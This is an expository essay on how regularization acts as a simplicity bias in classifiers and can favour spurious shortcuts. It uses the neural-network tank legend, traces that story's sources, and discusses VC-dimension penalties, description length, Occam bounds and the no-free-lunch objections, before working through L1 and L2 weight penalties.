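# Regularization as a simplicity bias in classifiers, and why it can favour spurious shortcuts

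## The tank photographs and the terms they introduce

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam, or X-rays into healthy and diseased. It gets its decision rule from a training procedure, which takes examples that people have already labelled with the right category and adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its answers match the labels. Usually many rules match about equally well but can disagree about inputs outside the examples, so something other than the examples has to determine which rule training produces. Regularization is anything in training that favours some rules over others apart from their fit to the examples. Its most familiar forms penalize complexity or large parameters, which pushes training towards rules that are simple in some sense.

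That push often makes a classifier more accurate on new inputs of the same kind as the examples. It can do harm when an easily detected property happens to accompany the label in the examples and the property that determines the label is harder to detect. The usual illustration is a story about photographs of tanks and a neural network, which is a classifier built from many simple connected units with an adjustable number, called a weight, on each connection. The story is probably a legend, but most of the subject's vocabulary comes from it, and some of the ways people garble it matter.

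### The story in its usual form

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Gwern Branwen, gathers about twenty tellings of the story. The best known is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, who published it in 2008 with the warning that he had never tracked down an original source. In his version, the US Army wants to detect camouflaged tanks. Its researchers have 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train a neural network on 50 of each until it classifies all 100 correctly, then test it on the other 100, and it gets every one right. The researchers hand the system to the Pentagon, which soon returns it because it does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

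Write x for a photograph, y for its label (1 for a tank, 0 for none) and f for the network's rule, which depends on its parameters θ. The training loss is the average error of that rule over the n training examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

The simplest ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so L is the share of training photographs that the rule misclassifies. Practical training mostly uses smoother versions of ℓ that also depend on how confident each answer is, because the procedure works by finding small changes in θ that reduce the error. In the story, n is 100 and L falls to zero with the simplest ℓ.

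The researchers kept the second batch of 100 photographs out of training as a held-out test, to see how the finished rule does on pictures it could not have memorized. The same photographers took these pictures on the same days as the training pictures, so they are in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same source as the training set. The Pentagon's photographs were taken elsewhere in different weather, so they are out-of-distribution.

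A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label even when conditions change. In the tank story, it is the shape of a tank. A spurious feature, such as the brightness of the photograph, accompanies the label in the training data without determining it. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious feature and works only while the correlation lasts. The shortcut here is a very simple rule, which is to answer "tank" if the picture is dark.

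Sorting photographs by label and weather together gives four groups, and the whole difficulty shows up in the second column.

| Group | Photographs in the original 200 | Rule using tank shape | Rule using brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, cloudy | 100 | right | right |
| No tank, sunny | 100 | right | right |
| Tank, sunny | 0 | right | wrong |
| No tank, cloudy | 0 | right | wrong |

The two rules give different answers only on photographs that nobody had taken, so no test on the original 200 could have told them apart, no matter how the researchers divided the pictures.

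The Pentagon's result also follows from the table. Suppose that half of the new photographs contain a tank, and that a share p of both the tank pictures and the empty ones are dark. The brightness rule is then right on a share p of the tank pictures and 1 − p of the empty ones, so its accuracy is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half for any p. Several versions of the story describe the new results as random, and they would look random to anyone who had not sorted the pictures by weather, even though the rule would label every dark picture "tank" and every bright one "no tank".

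Two measurements reveal this pattern. Worst-group accuracy is found by grouping examples by both label and spurious feature, then taking the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. On a balanced set of new photographs, the brightness rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero and an average accuracy of 50 per cent. Reliance is how much a model's output changes when one shuffles or replaces a single feature and leaves the others unchanged. Here, one could measure it by brightening a photograph of a tank, changing nothing else, and checking whether the model's answer flips.

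### Memorizing the pictures and learning the weather

Retellings often confuse two failures that have different causes. One is overfitting, in which a rule fits its training examples much better than it fits new examples from the same source. In an extreme case, a network with enough parameters could in principle have memorized the label of each of the 100 training photographs. It would then have zero training loss but no useful rule for classifying a new photograph.

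A held-out test is meant to detect memorization. A rule that had only stored the training pictures would do no better than chance on the other 100, and the probability of getting 100 yes-or-no questions right by chance is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10³⁰. So if the held-out score in the story was perfect, the network had found a real regularity that ran through all 200 photographs but had nothing to do with tanks. The held-out test could not reveal this, because a good score supports a prediction about more pictures from the same source, and the Pentagon's pictures came from a different one.

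In many versions of the tank story, the network succeeds on held-out photographs and fails only on photographs from a different source. In Neil Fraser's 1998 version, the scientists keep half of the photographs in a vault, and the network passes a test on them before anything goes wrong. Other versions leave out the successful test. In Andrew Ilachinski's 2001 version, the network learns every image in the database and then does no better than chance on images from outside the training set. In Dennis Polis's 2012 version, the network fails badly on different photographs right after training. Both writers blame the light or the weather, but memorization would explain the failures equally well. Branwen complains that some versions describe overfitting, where a network fails on held-out data, while others describe dataset bias, where it fails on data from a different source, and that the tellers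 do not always notice the difference.

More photographs from the same few days would help against memorization, because a list of special cases has to grow with every picture while a genuine regularity does not. They would not help against the brightness rule, which would classify the new photographs correctly too. Complexity penalties are likewise a standard treatment for overfitting, since a rule made of 100 special cases is complicated by almost any measure. But a rule that compares average brightness with a threshold is very simple, so penalizing complexity gives no obvious protection against it.

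### Where the story came from

The versions disagree on nearly every detail. In Yudkowsky's and Fraser's versions, the tanks were photographed under cloud, but in the earliest printed version that Branwen reproduces in full, they were photographed in sunshine. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in a 2011 interview that the cause was two rolls of film that had been developed differently, and that the researchers found out within hours. In Blay Whitby's 2012 book, the tanks were photographed in the morning and the empty range after lunch, and the network had learned to detect the angle of the shadows. In N. Katherine Hayles's 2006 version, the task is to separate real tanks from plywood cutouts. In Gordon Rugg's 2007 version, it is to separate NATO tanks from Warsaw Pact tanks, and the failure comes in a live demonstration to the military. One of Branwen's informants remembers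 hearing a version about pigeons in 1984, and a 2002 lecture at Rice University set the story in Desert Storm, with flattering pictures of friendly tanks and blurry spy photographs of enemy ones.

Contradictions of this kind don't prove that nothing happened, since true stories also change in retelling. Nobody has produced a report, a date or the name of a researcher, which is a stronger reason for doubt. When people who tell the story cite anything, they cite other recent versions, and the citations tend to go back no further than *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), by the philosopher and long-standing AI critic Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. The brothers set the events in the early days of the perceptron, the neural network of the late 1950s and 1960s, and include the successful held-out test. They also call the story a "legend" and give no source.

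Jeff Kaufman points out in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that Hubert Dreyfus used nearly the same passage in a book of the same year, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, but left the qualifier out. Kaufman thought it pretty likely that somebody had made the story up to illustrate a common mistake, and he gave three reasons. First, the earliest sources already doubted the story, although by his initial estimate the events would have been only five to ten years old. Second, the story lets listeners feel cleverer than the experts. Third, nobody had come forward to set the record straight, although many people must have worked on such projects. He withdrew part of the first reason in 2017, after a commenter showed him that work on recognizing tanks went back to the early 1960s, which leaves much more time for a real event to turn into a legend.

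Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who ran an imaging company in the 1960s, wrote to Yudkowsky in February 2013 that the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, he had heard a speaker at a meeting in Los Angeles present a paper on training a random net to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and remarked that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had merely trained itself to distinguish a bright picture from a dim one. In the email, which Branwen quotes in full, Fredkin doesn't mention anyone testing this suggestion, and his account rests on his memory alone.

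Researchers did work on recognizing tanks at about the time of the legend. In *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, Kanal and Randall (1964), who worked at the Philco Corporation in Pennsylvania, described a two-level statistical procedure for detecting complex targets in aerial photographs. The first level applied a set of classification functions to small areas of the image, and the second combined their partial decisions. Laveen Kanal recalled the project in a 1991 foreword that Branwen reproduces. By his account, the method recognized tanks well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports, and the promised money then went to a group working on optical filtering. Kanal mentions no embarrassing failure, though a project's own leader might leave one out. According to Branwen, the 1964 paper doesn't mention one either, and its image counts resemble those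 in the legend.

The Philco group also removed overall brightness from its images, which bears directly on the brightness explanation. It did so by applying a Laplacian, an operation that compares each point of an image with its surroundings. The simplest digital form replaces each pixel with the sum of its four neighbours minus four times the pixel itself. If the whole photograph is brightened by an amount b, the sum and the subtracted term both rise by 4b, so the result does not change. According to an earlier report from the same project, which Branwen quotes, the operation eliminates the absolute brightness scale. A classifier working on such images could not have used overall brightness.

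Branwen opens the essay by claiming that the work behind the story could not have had the flaw the story describes. In the body, Branwen says only that it is unclear whether the algorithm could have used global brightness, and that the lighting appears to have been similar across the photographs. This more cautious claim is better, because a Laplacian discards overall brightness but keeps edges, including those of shadows. In Dreyfus and Dreyfus's version of the story, the network learned to distinguish woods with shadows from woods without them, and a Laplacian would not necessarily remove that cue.

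Branwen then reconstructs how the legend formed in seven steps, mostly by conjecture. Documents support the existence of the Philco project, Kanal's account of what became of it, Fredkin's account of his question, and the appearance of the legend in print by 1992. The links between these are guesses. Fredkin named neither the speaker nor the paper, so nothing establishes that he heard Kanal or Randall. Others were also working in the field. Murray (1961) reported experiments on operations typical of aerial photo interpretation and planned further work with machines related to the perceptron. Branwen also guesses that the speaker had no answer to the question, that someone in the audience passed it on and it became a statement in the retelling, that the Army's secrecy kept a rebuttal from circulating, and that the resulting story eventually reached Hubert Dreyfus. Branwen further argues that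 Fredkin was well connected and would have heard, and said so, if anyone had confirmed his suspicion. This argument from silence is reasonable, but weak after half a century. The reconstruction as a whole seems plausible, but a different series of events, starting from a different talk, would explain the same documents.

So the story most likely began as an objection that somebody raised and nobody is known to have tested. Whether failures of this type are common in modern systems is a separate question, which depends on evidence from systems that people have examined. Branwen thinks they are not common.

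### What the story leaves open

The usual versions have another limitation, which would remain even if every word were true. They mention no penalty. In Fraser's telling the network changes its weights at random after each wrong answer until it answers correctly, and that is the entire training procedure. Explicit regularization would add a second term to what training tries to make small:

L(θ) + λ Ω(θ)

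Here Ω measures how complex the rule is or how large its parameters are, and the penalty strength λ sets how much Ω counts relative to fit. One common choice of Ω is the sum of the squared weights, called an L2 penalty. Another approach penalizes description length, the number of bits needed to state the rule plus the bits needed to state the labels given that rule. Regularization can also be implicit, when the preference comes from the design of the model or the procedure that adjusts the weights, with no added term. A learning procedure has a simplicity bias if it favours simple functions over complex ones under some stated measure of simplicity. The tank story contains no explicit penalty and no information about an implicit one, so it cannot count as evidence that regularization produces shortcuts.

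The tank story does illustrate that the data allowed two rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus drew a similar lesson. They wrote that a designer has in mind some definition of what makes two inputs the same type. When the network gives an unexpected answer, one may say that it failed to generalize, or equally that it had been using another definition all along. Later in the paper they explain this by the number of parameters. A network has so many adjustable parameters that even correct answers to tens of thousands of cases do not determine them uniquely, and so do not determine its answers to other inputs. A model that can fit every training example, usually in many different ways, is now called overparameterized. Two networks with different starting weights, different codings of the input or different procedures for adjusting the weights can agree on every training case but differ completely on new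 ones.

The brothers concluded that a network would have to resemble a human brain in size, structure and upbringing to generalize as people do. Their argument supports only a much weaker claim, that something besides the training cases must determine how the network generalizes. Their own comparison with number-sequence puzzles suggests that this could be a preference for simplicity. Such puzzles always have more than one defensible answer, they observe, and people converge on the same one because they share a sense of what is simple. A learning procedure may also favour simple answers, through a penalty or a built-in preference, but its measure of simplicity need not match the human one. The tank is obvious to a person looking at the photograph, but a machine that receives a grid of pixel values can compute their average far more easily than the outline of a partly hidden vehicle.

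If training loss is simply the number of errors, the shape rule and the brightness rule both have a loss of zero, so their totals differ only by λ times the difference between their penalties. Any positive λ, however small, therefore favours the rule with the smaller penalty Ω. At λ = 0 the two totals are equal, and the outcome depends on the initial weights and how the training procedure changed them.

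## Penalties on complex hypotheses

The shape rule and the brightness rule perform equally well on the training photographs, so the choice between them depends entirely on how Ω measures complexity. The three standard measures are the richness of the family of rules the candidate comes from, the number of bits needed to write the rule down, and the probability assigned to the rule before anyone saw the data. They come from different fields, but counting bits and assigning probabilities are the same calculation, and a special case of the family measure comes close to it. Researchers call a candidate rule a hypothesis, h, and the set of candidates a hypothesis class, H.

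### Rich and poor families of rules

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis set out structural risk minimization in a 1974 book. A family of rules that can produce any pattern of labels will fit the training examples even if they contain nothing to learn, so a good fit from such a family is weak evidence of a real pattern. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible combination of labels.

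The family of rules "answer tank if the average brightness is below t", where training can adjust t, has a VC dimension of 1. For a single photograph, some t gives the answer "tank" and another gives "no tank", but for two photographs, no t labels the brighter one a tank and the darker one not. The VC dimension can differ greatly from the number of parameters. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, repeats Vapnik's example of a family built from the function sin(αx), which has one adjustable parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension, because there are arbitrarily large sets of points that can be labelled in every possible way by changing α.

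To use the method, a designer arranges families H₁, H₂, … in a sequence before seeing the data and gives each a weight w(k), with weights that sum to at most 1. Training then picks the rule with the smallest total of training error and penalty. Up to a constant factor, the penalty for a rule from family Hₖ is

√[ ( VCdim(Hₖ) + ln(1/w(k)) + ln(1/δ) ) / n ]

where n is the number of training examples and δ is the probability of failure one is willing to accept. The penalty is a cautious estimate of how much worse the rule might do on new examples from the same source than it did in training.

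Suppose there are 100 photographs, δ is 0.05, two families have equal weight and the constant is 1. The penalty for the brightness thresholds is 0.22. A family flexible enough to learn outlines from pixels might have a VC dimension of 50, which is very low for a neural network, and its penalty would be 0.73. To be selected, it would have to classify at least 52 more of the 100 photographs correctly than the brightness rule, which already classifies them all correctly. With 10,000 photographs from the same few days, the penalties fall to 0.02 and 0.07, and the brightness rule is still selected.

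This result assumes that the outline detector must be learned from the same photographs. If the researchers had already had a program that scored how tank-like an outline was, the rules "answer tank if the score is above t" would also have had a VC dimension of 1. VC dimension measures how many labellings a family of rules can produce, regardless of how hard each rule is to compute.

### Bits for the rule and bits for the labels

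The information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed the principle of minimum description length in 1978. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the 100 training photographs, but only the sender has the labels. The sender can transmit the labels one by one, using 100 bits, or transmit a rule for predicting them plus whatever else the receiver needs to recover them. If the rule gives the correct label a probability p, an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for that label. This is 0 bits if p is 1, 1 bit if p is 0.5, and 6.6 bits if p is 0.01.

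Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, apply this two-part code to spurious features. In the notation used here, the total is

J(h) = L(h) + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, h)

where L(h) is the number of bits for the rule and the sum is the number of bits for the labels. Let the brightness rule take 20 bits and the shape rule 200. These figures are invented, and a real outline detector would need far more than 200 bits, but they are enough to show how the totals behave when both rules fit perfectly.

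| What the sender transmits | Bits for 100 photographs | Bits for 1,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The labels, one by one | 100 | 1,000 |
| The shape rule | 200 | 200 |
| The brightness rule | 20 | 20 |

With 100 photographs, the shape rule takes more bits than a list of the labels, so it would be rejected even if the brightness rule were not an option. With 1,000, the shape rule takes far fewer bits than the list, but the brightness rule takes fewer still. If the brightness rule made occasional mistakes, the number of bits needed to correct them would grow with the data, and the shape rule could end up needing fewer bits overall.

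Dividing J(h) by n gives the average loss per photograph plus L(h)/n. This is the regularized loss L(θ) + λΩ(θ), where Ω is the length of the rule and λ is 1/n. Nobody has to choose a penalty strength, because both parts of the message are measured in the same unit.

A Bayesian statistician would start from a prior, P(h), which is the probability of each rule before the data arrive. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of a rule, meaning its probability given the data, is proportional to its prior times the probability it gave to the labels. Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives

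−log₂ P(h | data) = −log₂ P(h) + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, h) + constant

If the prior is 2^(−L(h)), then −log₂ P(h) is L(h), and the right-hand side is J(h) plus the same constant for every rule. So the rule with the shortest two-part message also has the highest posterior probability. The prior is valid if no rule's description is the beginning of another's, because the values of 2^(−L(h)) then add up to at most 1. If they add up to less, rescaling them doesn't change the ranking. Taking the negative logarithm of a Gaussian or Laplace prior on a network's weights similarly gives a penalty on their size.

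Each extra bit in a rule's description halves its prior probability, so the brightness rule begins 2¹⁸⁰ times as probable as the shape rule, or about 10⁵⁴ times. Photographs that both rules label correctly with equal confidence do not change these odds. Only a photograph on which the rules disagree can change them, and the researchers had none. Nobody who knew what the system was for would have assigned these odds, because they depend only on the lengths of the two descriptions, which contain nothing about what the Army wanted.

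Structural risk minimization can be set up in nearly the same way. Sterkenburg describes a version, taken from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in which every family contains a single rule. The VC term is the same for every family, so the penalties differ only because of the weights. With a weight of 2^(−L(h)), the penalty grows with the square root of L(h), whereas J(h) grows with L(h) itself. The two methods can therefore disagree when one rule fits better than another, but both choose the shorter of two rules that fit equally well.

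### What a perfect fit guarantees

The classic argument that a short rule should predict well comes from Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) in *Occam's razor*, named after the medieval maxim to prefer the simpler explanation. They showed that any fast method for finding a nearly shortest rule consistent with the examples is also a method for learning to predict, in a precise sense due to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who required that the learned rule probably be approximately correct. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, also prove a version for finite classes of rules that needs only elementary probability.

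Call a rule bad if its error on new examples is above ε. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets n independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the class contains |H| rules, the probability that any bad rule fits all the examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ. Since (1 − ε)ⁿ is at most e^(−εn), this probability is no more than δ whenever

n ≥ ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

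With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every rule in the class that fits them all has an error of at most ε.

When ε and δ are both 0.05, the formula gives (13.86 + 3.00)/0.05, or about 337 examples, for the class of 2²⁰ rules that take exactly 20 bits to write. For the 2²⁰⁰ rules of 200 bits, it gives (138.63 + 3.00)/0.05, or about 2,833. Each extra bit doubles the class and adds about 14 examples.

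The same formula can be solved for ε using the 100 photographs in the tank story. With 95 per cent confidence, a 20-bit rule that fits them all has an error below 17 per cent. For a 200-bit rule, the bound is above 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. The held-out test gives a stronger result because the researchers had settled on one rule before they looked at the second hundred photographs. That makes |H| = 1, so a perfect score on the 100 new photographs puts the error below 3 per cent.

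Researchers must fix the class H before they look at the data. Otherwise they could write an elaborate rule that fits every photograph, declare it the only member of H and claim the 3 per cent guarantee for it. Sterkenburg discusses a version of this trick and answers that such guarantees concern the probability of drawing a misleading sample, so they don't support a class tailored to a sample already drawn.

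The other assumption, which matters more here, is that the examples come independently from one fixed source. In Kearns and Vazirani's version, "error" means error on further examples from that source. The brightness rule has zero error on further pictures like the original 200. It satisfies the theorem and gets a better guarantee from it than the rule that recognizes tanks. But the Pentagon measured error on different photographs, which the theorem doesn't cover.

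The guarantee extends to some new sources. If the correct labels still follow the same rule and no kind of photograph is more than c times as common in the new source as in the old, an error of ε on the old source becomes at most cε on the new one. But sunlit tanks went from never appearing to making up perhaps a quarter of the pictures, so no finite c is large enough. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, observe that the effect of relaxing the same-source assumption is often hard to assess, and that this limits any lesson for Occam's razor.

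### The dispute over Occam's razor

Even within a single source, the theorem probably has little to do with simplicity. The proof uses only the number of rules in the class. Short rules do well because there are few of them, and any other small class would do as well. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi lists all possible rules in some order and keeps only those whose serial number is m^(m^m) for a prime m no larger than the number of examples. With 100 examples, that leaves 25 rules. The last is number 97^(97^97), which has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the rule would generally be an enormous program. Yet if one of the 25 fits all 100 examples, the formula gives an error bound of about 6 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the class of 20-bit rules.

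"Rule number 97^(97^97)" could be called simple, since that is a short description in a language that numbers the rules. But the members of any small class fixed in advance can be numbered, so "simple" would then mean little more than "belonging to a class chosen in advance". Mingard and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, conclude that the 1987 paper is not really about Occam's razor, despite its title.

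The philosopher Daniel Herrmann took the point further in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which searches only the most complex rules in a class and, he argued, learns from just as few examples. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that the algorithm is not well defined, because a rule can have infinitely many descriptions, so there may be no most complex one. Complexity does have a minimum of zero, so one can start with the shortest rules and raise the limit until the search includes the right one, without knowing anything else about it. They regard this as a practical reason to search in order of length, but agree with Herrmann that it gives no reason to believe short rules. Shalizi has since added that the Anti-Occam algorithms seem to him to be well defined but to depend on how one writes the rules down, as the original Occam algorithms do.

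That dependence is a serious problem for any penalty on length. In a language whose basic operations are sums and comparisons of pixel values, the brightness rule is short and the shape rule is long. In a language with a built-in command for detecting tank outlines, the shape rule could be the shorter one. By a standard theorem, changing from one general-purpose language to another alters the length of the shortest description of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between them. The choice of language therefore matters little when descriptions run to billions of bits, but it could reverse a difference of 180 bits, because the translator might well be longer than that. Marty and colleagues build the dependence into their theory by measuring a rule's length relative to the learning algorithm, which may already contain knowledge about the task.

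VC dimension avoids part of the problem because redescribing a family of rules does not change it, which is why Sterkenburg considers it a more robust notion of simplicity. But it applies to whole families, and the designer still decides how to divide the rules into families and how to weight them. The mathematics gives a guarantee for every such choice but does not determine which one is right.

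Even if everyone agreed on a language, the shorter of two rules would not necessarily be more likely to be true, or even to predict better. Pedro Domingos, whom Keinath-Esmail and Louis count among the earlier critics, separated two versions of the razor in 1999. Under the first, a person choosing between rules that predict equally well takes the simpler one because simplicity is useful in itself, for instance because it makes a rule easier to read. Under the second, a person choosing between rules with equal *training* error takes the simpler one because it will probably predict better. Domingos accepted the first and rejected the second as a general principle. The tank rules are a counterexample to the second if one counts the Pentagon's photographs, because the rules had equal training error and the simpler one did worse. If one counts only photographs from the original source, the two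 rules predict equally well and the simpler one takes less computation to run, so one would choose the brightness rule even under the version Domingos accepted.

Sterkenburg defends the razor as a means to an end, without claiming that the truth is simple. Someone who wants to learn from a very flexible set of rules, with a guarantee that links training error to later error, has to give up some fit for simplicity. The guarantee holds whether or not the best rule is simple, though it is weaker if that rule sits late in the sequence. He admits that he has not quite proved his first premise, because he cannot rule out some other method with similar guarantees. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes an earlier version of the argument and objects that the word "simplicity" is rather vague. The objection seems fair for the choice of which families come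 first, but not for VC dimension, which has an exact definition. The end Sterkenburg has in mind is low error on the original source, which the brightness rule achieves.

The no-free-lunch theorems are the most general objection to preferring simplicity. David Wolpert's version averages a learner's accuracy over all possible labellings of the inputs, weighted equally. For any photograph outside the training set, half of the labellings that agree with the training data label it a tank and half do not. Every learner therefore averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen examples, whether it prefers simple rules, complex rules or rules chosen at random, so no preference can be best for all problems.

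Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, reply that the average is over the wrong problems. Counting all labellings equally assumes that the labels are coin flips, which almost never have a short description. There are fewer than 2²¹ descriptions of 20 bits or less, but 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label 100 photographs, so the probability that random labels fit any such description is below 1 in 10²³. Real labels are much easier to compress. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks to predict them, compressed the networks, and added up the bits for the network, the decompression program and the remaining errors in the labels. On most of the tables of data, and on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels.

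I think this is a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorems. It makes a preference for simple rules reasonable on the data people collect, though it depends on an empirical fact about those data. It doesn't help with the tank example, because those labels are compressible too, and the brightness rule is their shortest description. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between poor generalization from a given source, which their theorems address, and failures on out-of-distribution examples.

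*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025), a position paper, recommends keeping the class of functions as flexible as possible and adding a soft preference for simple ones, which penalizes complex functions without excluding them. Designers often restrict the class instead, for instance to straight lines or low-order polynomials, to protect against overfitting. Wilson's running example is a polynomial with many terms, in which each coefficient wⱼ has a penalty of γʲwⱼ², with γ above 1 so that higher powers of x are penalized more. He compared a 2nd-order polynomial, an unpenalized 15th-order one and a 15th-order one with this kind of penalty on three regression problems of differing complexity. The penalized polynomial did as well as or better than the others at every size of training set.

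Wilson supports the advice with a relative of the Occam bound that allows for training errors. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ training error + √[ ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / 2n ]

Here P(h) can be any prior fixed in advance, even one that nobody believes. With a prior based on description length, one can train a network, compress it, measure the size of the file and put that size into the formula. Wilson cites a calculation of this kind for a network with millions of parameters, which bounded its error on CIFAR-10 below 16.6 per cent with at least 95 per cent confidence. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, so an enormous network can still count as simple if it compresses well. As before, the bound applies only if the new examples come from the same source as the training examples.

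For the tank problem, a soft preference has a clear advantage over a hard restriction. A designer who allowed only brightness thresholds could never get a tank detector, whatever pictures the photographers took. A soft preference keeps the shape rule available with a penalty of 200 bits, which enough pictures of tanks in sunshine would outweigh. On the photographs the researchers had, both approaches produce a brightness rule.

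## Penalties on large weights

The length of a rule in bits does not respond smoothly to the small changes that training makes to parameters. Most designers therefore penalize the size of the weights, which does. The two usual objectives are

L2: L(w) + (λ/2) Σ wⱼ²

L1: L(w) + λ Σ |wⱼ|

where L(w) is again the training loss and the sums run over all the weights. The ½ only tidies later formulas. In linear regression, statisticians call the L2 version ridge and the L1 version the lasso. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trace the L2 penalty to Tikhonov's work of 1943 on problems with unstable solutions. They count a 1991 paper by Krogh and Hertz among the earliest systematic studies of it in neural networks.

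### What each penalty does in a training step

The standard training procedure is gradient descent. At each step it computes how fast the loss changes with each weight, then moves the weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets how far. The L2 penalty adds λwⱼ to the slope for weight wⱼ, so the step becomes

wⱼ ← (1 − ηλ)wⱼ − η ∂L/∂wⱼ

Each step first multiplies the weight by a number slightly below 1, which is why the method is also called weight decay. If η and λ are both 0.1, this multiplication shrinks every weight by 1 per cent per step. A weight with no effect on the loss halves about every 69 steps and never reaches zero.

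At each step, the L1 penalty subtracts the same amount, ηλ, from the magnitude of every weight. With the same settings, a useless weight of 1 reaches zero in 100 steps, and one of 0.1 reaches it in 10 steps.

The two penalties also produce different final weights. Under L2, training stops when λwⱼ equals the rate at which increasing wⱼ would reduce the loss, so any feature that helps at all keeps some weight, and the score is shared among these features. Under L1, a weight stays at exactly zero unless increasing it would reduce the loss at a rate greater than λ, so L1 removes features from the classifier.

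An L2 penalty and weight decay are the same for plain gradient descent, but they differ for Adam, a popular variant that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the shrinking term too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than others. In 2019 Loshchilov and Hutter proposed AdamW, which applies the shrinking separately so that every weight shrinks by the same proportion. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes a λ of 0.1 in AdamW as a kind of default for training language models.

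### The matching priors

Each penalty corresponds to a prior on the weights, in the same way that description length corresponds to a prior on rules. Suppose that ℓ, the loss on one example, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose also that, before seeing any data, a statistician expects each weight to follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². The negative logarithm of the posterior is then

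n L(w) + Σ wⱼ² / (2τ²) + constant

Dividing by n gives the L2 objective with λ = 1/(nτ²). A Laplace prior has density proportional to e^(−|w|/b), and the same steps give the L1 objective with λ = 1/(nb). In both cases, a wider prior means a weaker penalty.

The Laplace density has a sharper peak at zero than the Gaussian and falls more slowly far from it, so it penalizes a few large weights less. The probability that a weight is exactly zero is still zero. The zeros that L1 produces appear in the single most probable set of weights, but a typical draw from the posterior would have none. Few designers believe that either prior describes the world. They usually try several values of λ and keep the one that does best on held-out data.

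### Why small weights make a simple function

A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and labels the input "tank" if the score is positive. Between two inputs x and x′, the score changes by at most ‖w‖ · ‖x − x′‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. So ‖w‖ is the steepest slope of the score, and an L2 penalty favours gentle slopes. This tends to help on new photographs from the same source, because accidental differences between pictures then change the score only a little.

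Shrinking all the weights of a linear classifier by the same factor does not change its answers if it has no constant term, because every score shrinks by that factor and keeps its sign. The penalty affects the answers because practical losses also reward confidence in correct answers. Training therefore has to make some weights large, and the penalty favours those that add the most confidence for their size.

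For a neural network, the relation between weights and function is less direct. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019) derives it exactly for a network with a single input x and one hidden layer of unlimited width. The hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Unit i adds aᵢ · max(0, vᵢx + bᵢ) to the network's output. The graph of this term is flat on one side of a point and sloped on the other, and the slope changes by |aᵢvᵢ| at that point.

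Doubling vᵢ and bᵢ while halving aᵢ leaves the unit's contribution unchanged, so many settings of the weights produce the same curve. The setting with the smallest sum of squares has |aᵢ| = |vᵢ|, which makes ½(aᵢ² + vᵢ²) equal to |aᵢvᵢ|, the size of the bend. Summing this over all units gives the total bending of the curve, ∫|f″(x)|dx. The biases bᵢ are not penalized, so the penalty on a bend doesn't depend on where it is.

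The full theorem has a second term. The smallest possible value of half the sum of squared weights is

max( ∫|f″(x)|dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

where f′(−∞) and f′(+∞) are the slopes at the far left and far right. A straight line of slope m does not bend at all, but by this formula it costs 2|m|, because the network needs one unit for each half of the line. The penalty therefore falls on steepness as well as on bending.

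Joining the training points with straight lines therefore always gives a curve with the smallest possible penalty for passing through them, if the slopes beyond the end points are chosen well. Other curves may have the same penalty, so the penalty alone does not always determine which curve a network learns. Savarese and colleagues trained networks of 20 and 100 hidden units on the same 10 points with a very small λ. Both networks reached the minimum penalty of 4.35 but learned different curves, because a given change in slope adds the same penalty whether it is gradual or sharp.

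*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) extends the result to d inputs. To compute its measure, one applies a Laplacian raised to the power (d + 1)/2 to the function, sums the result over each flat slice through the input space, and adds up the absolute values of those sums. This measure is harder to picture than bending, but it still depends only on the function and the scale of its inputs.

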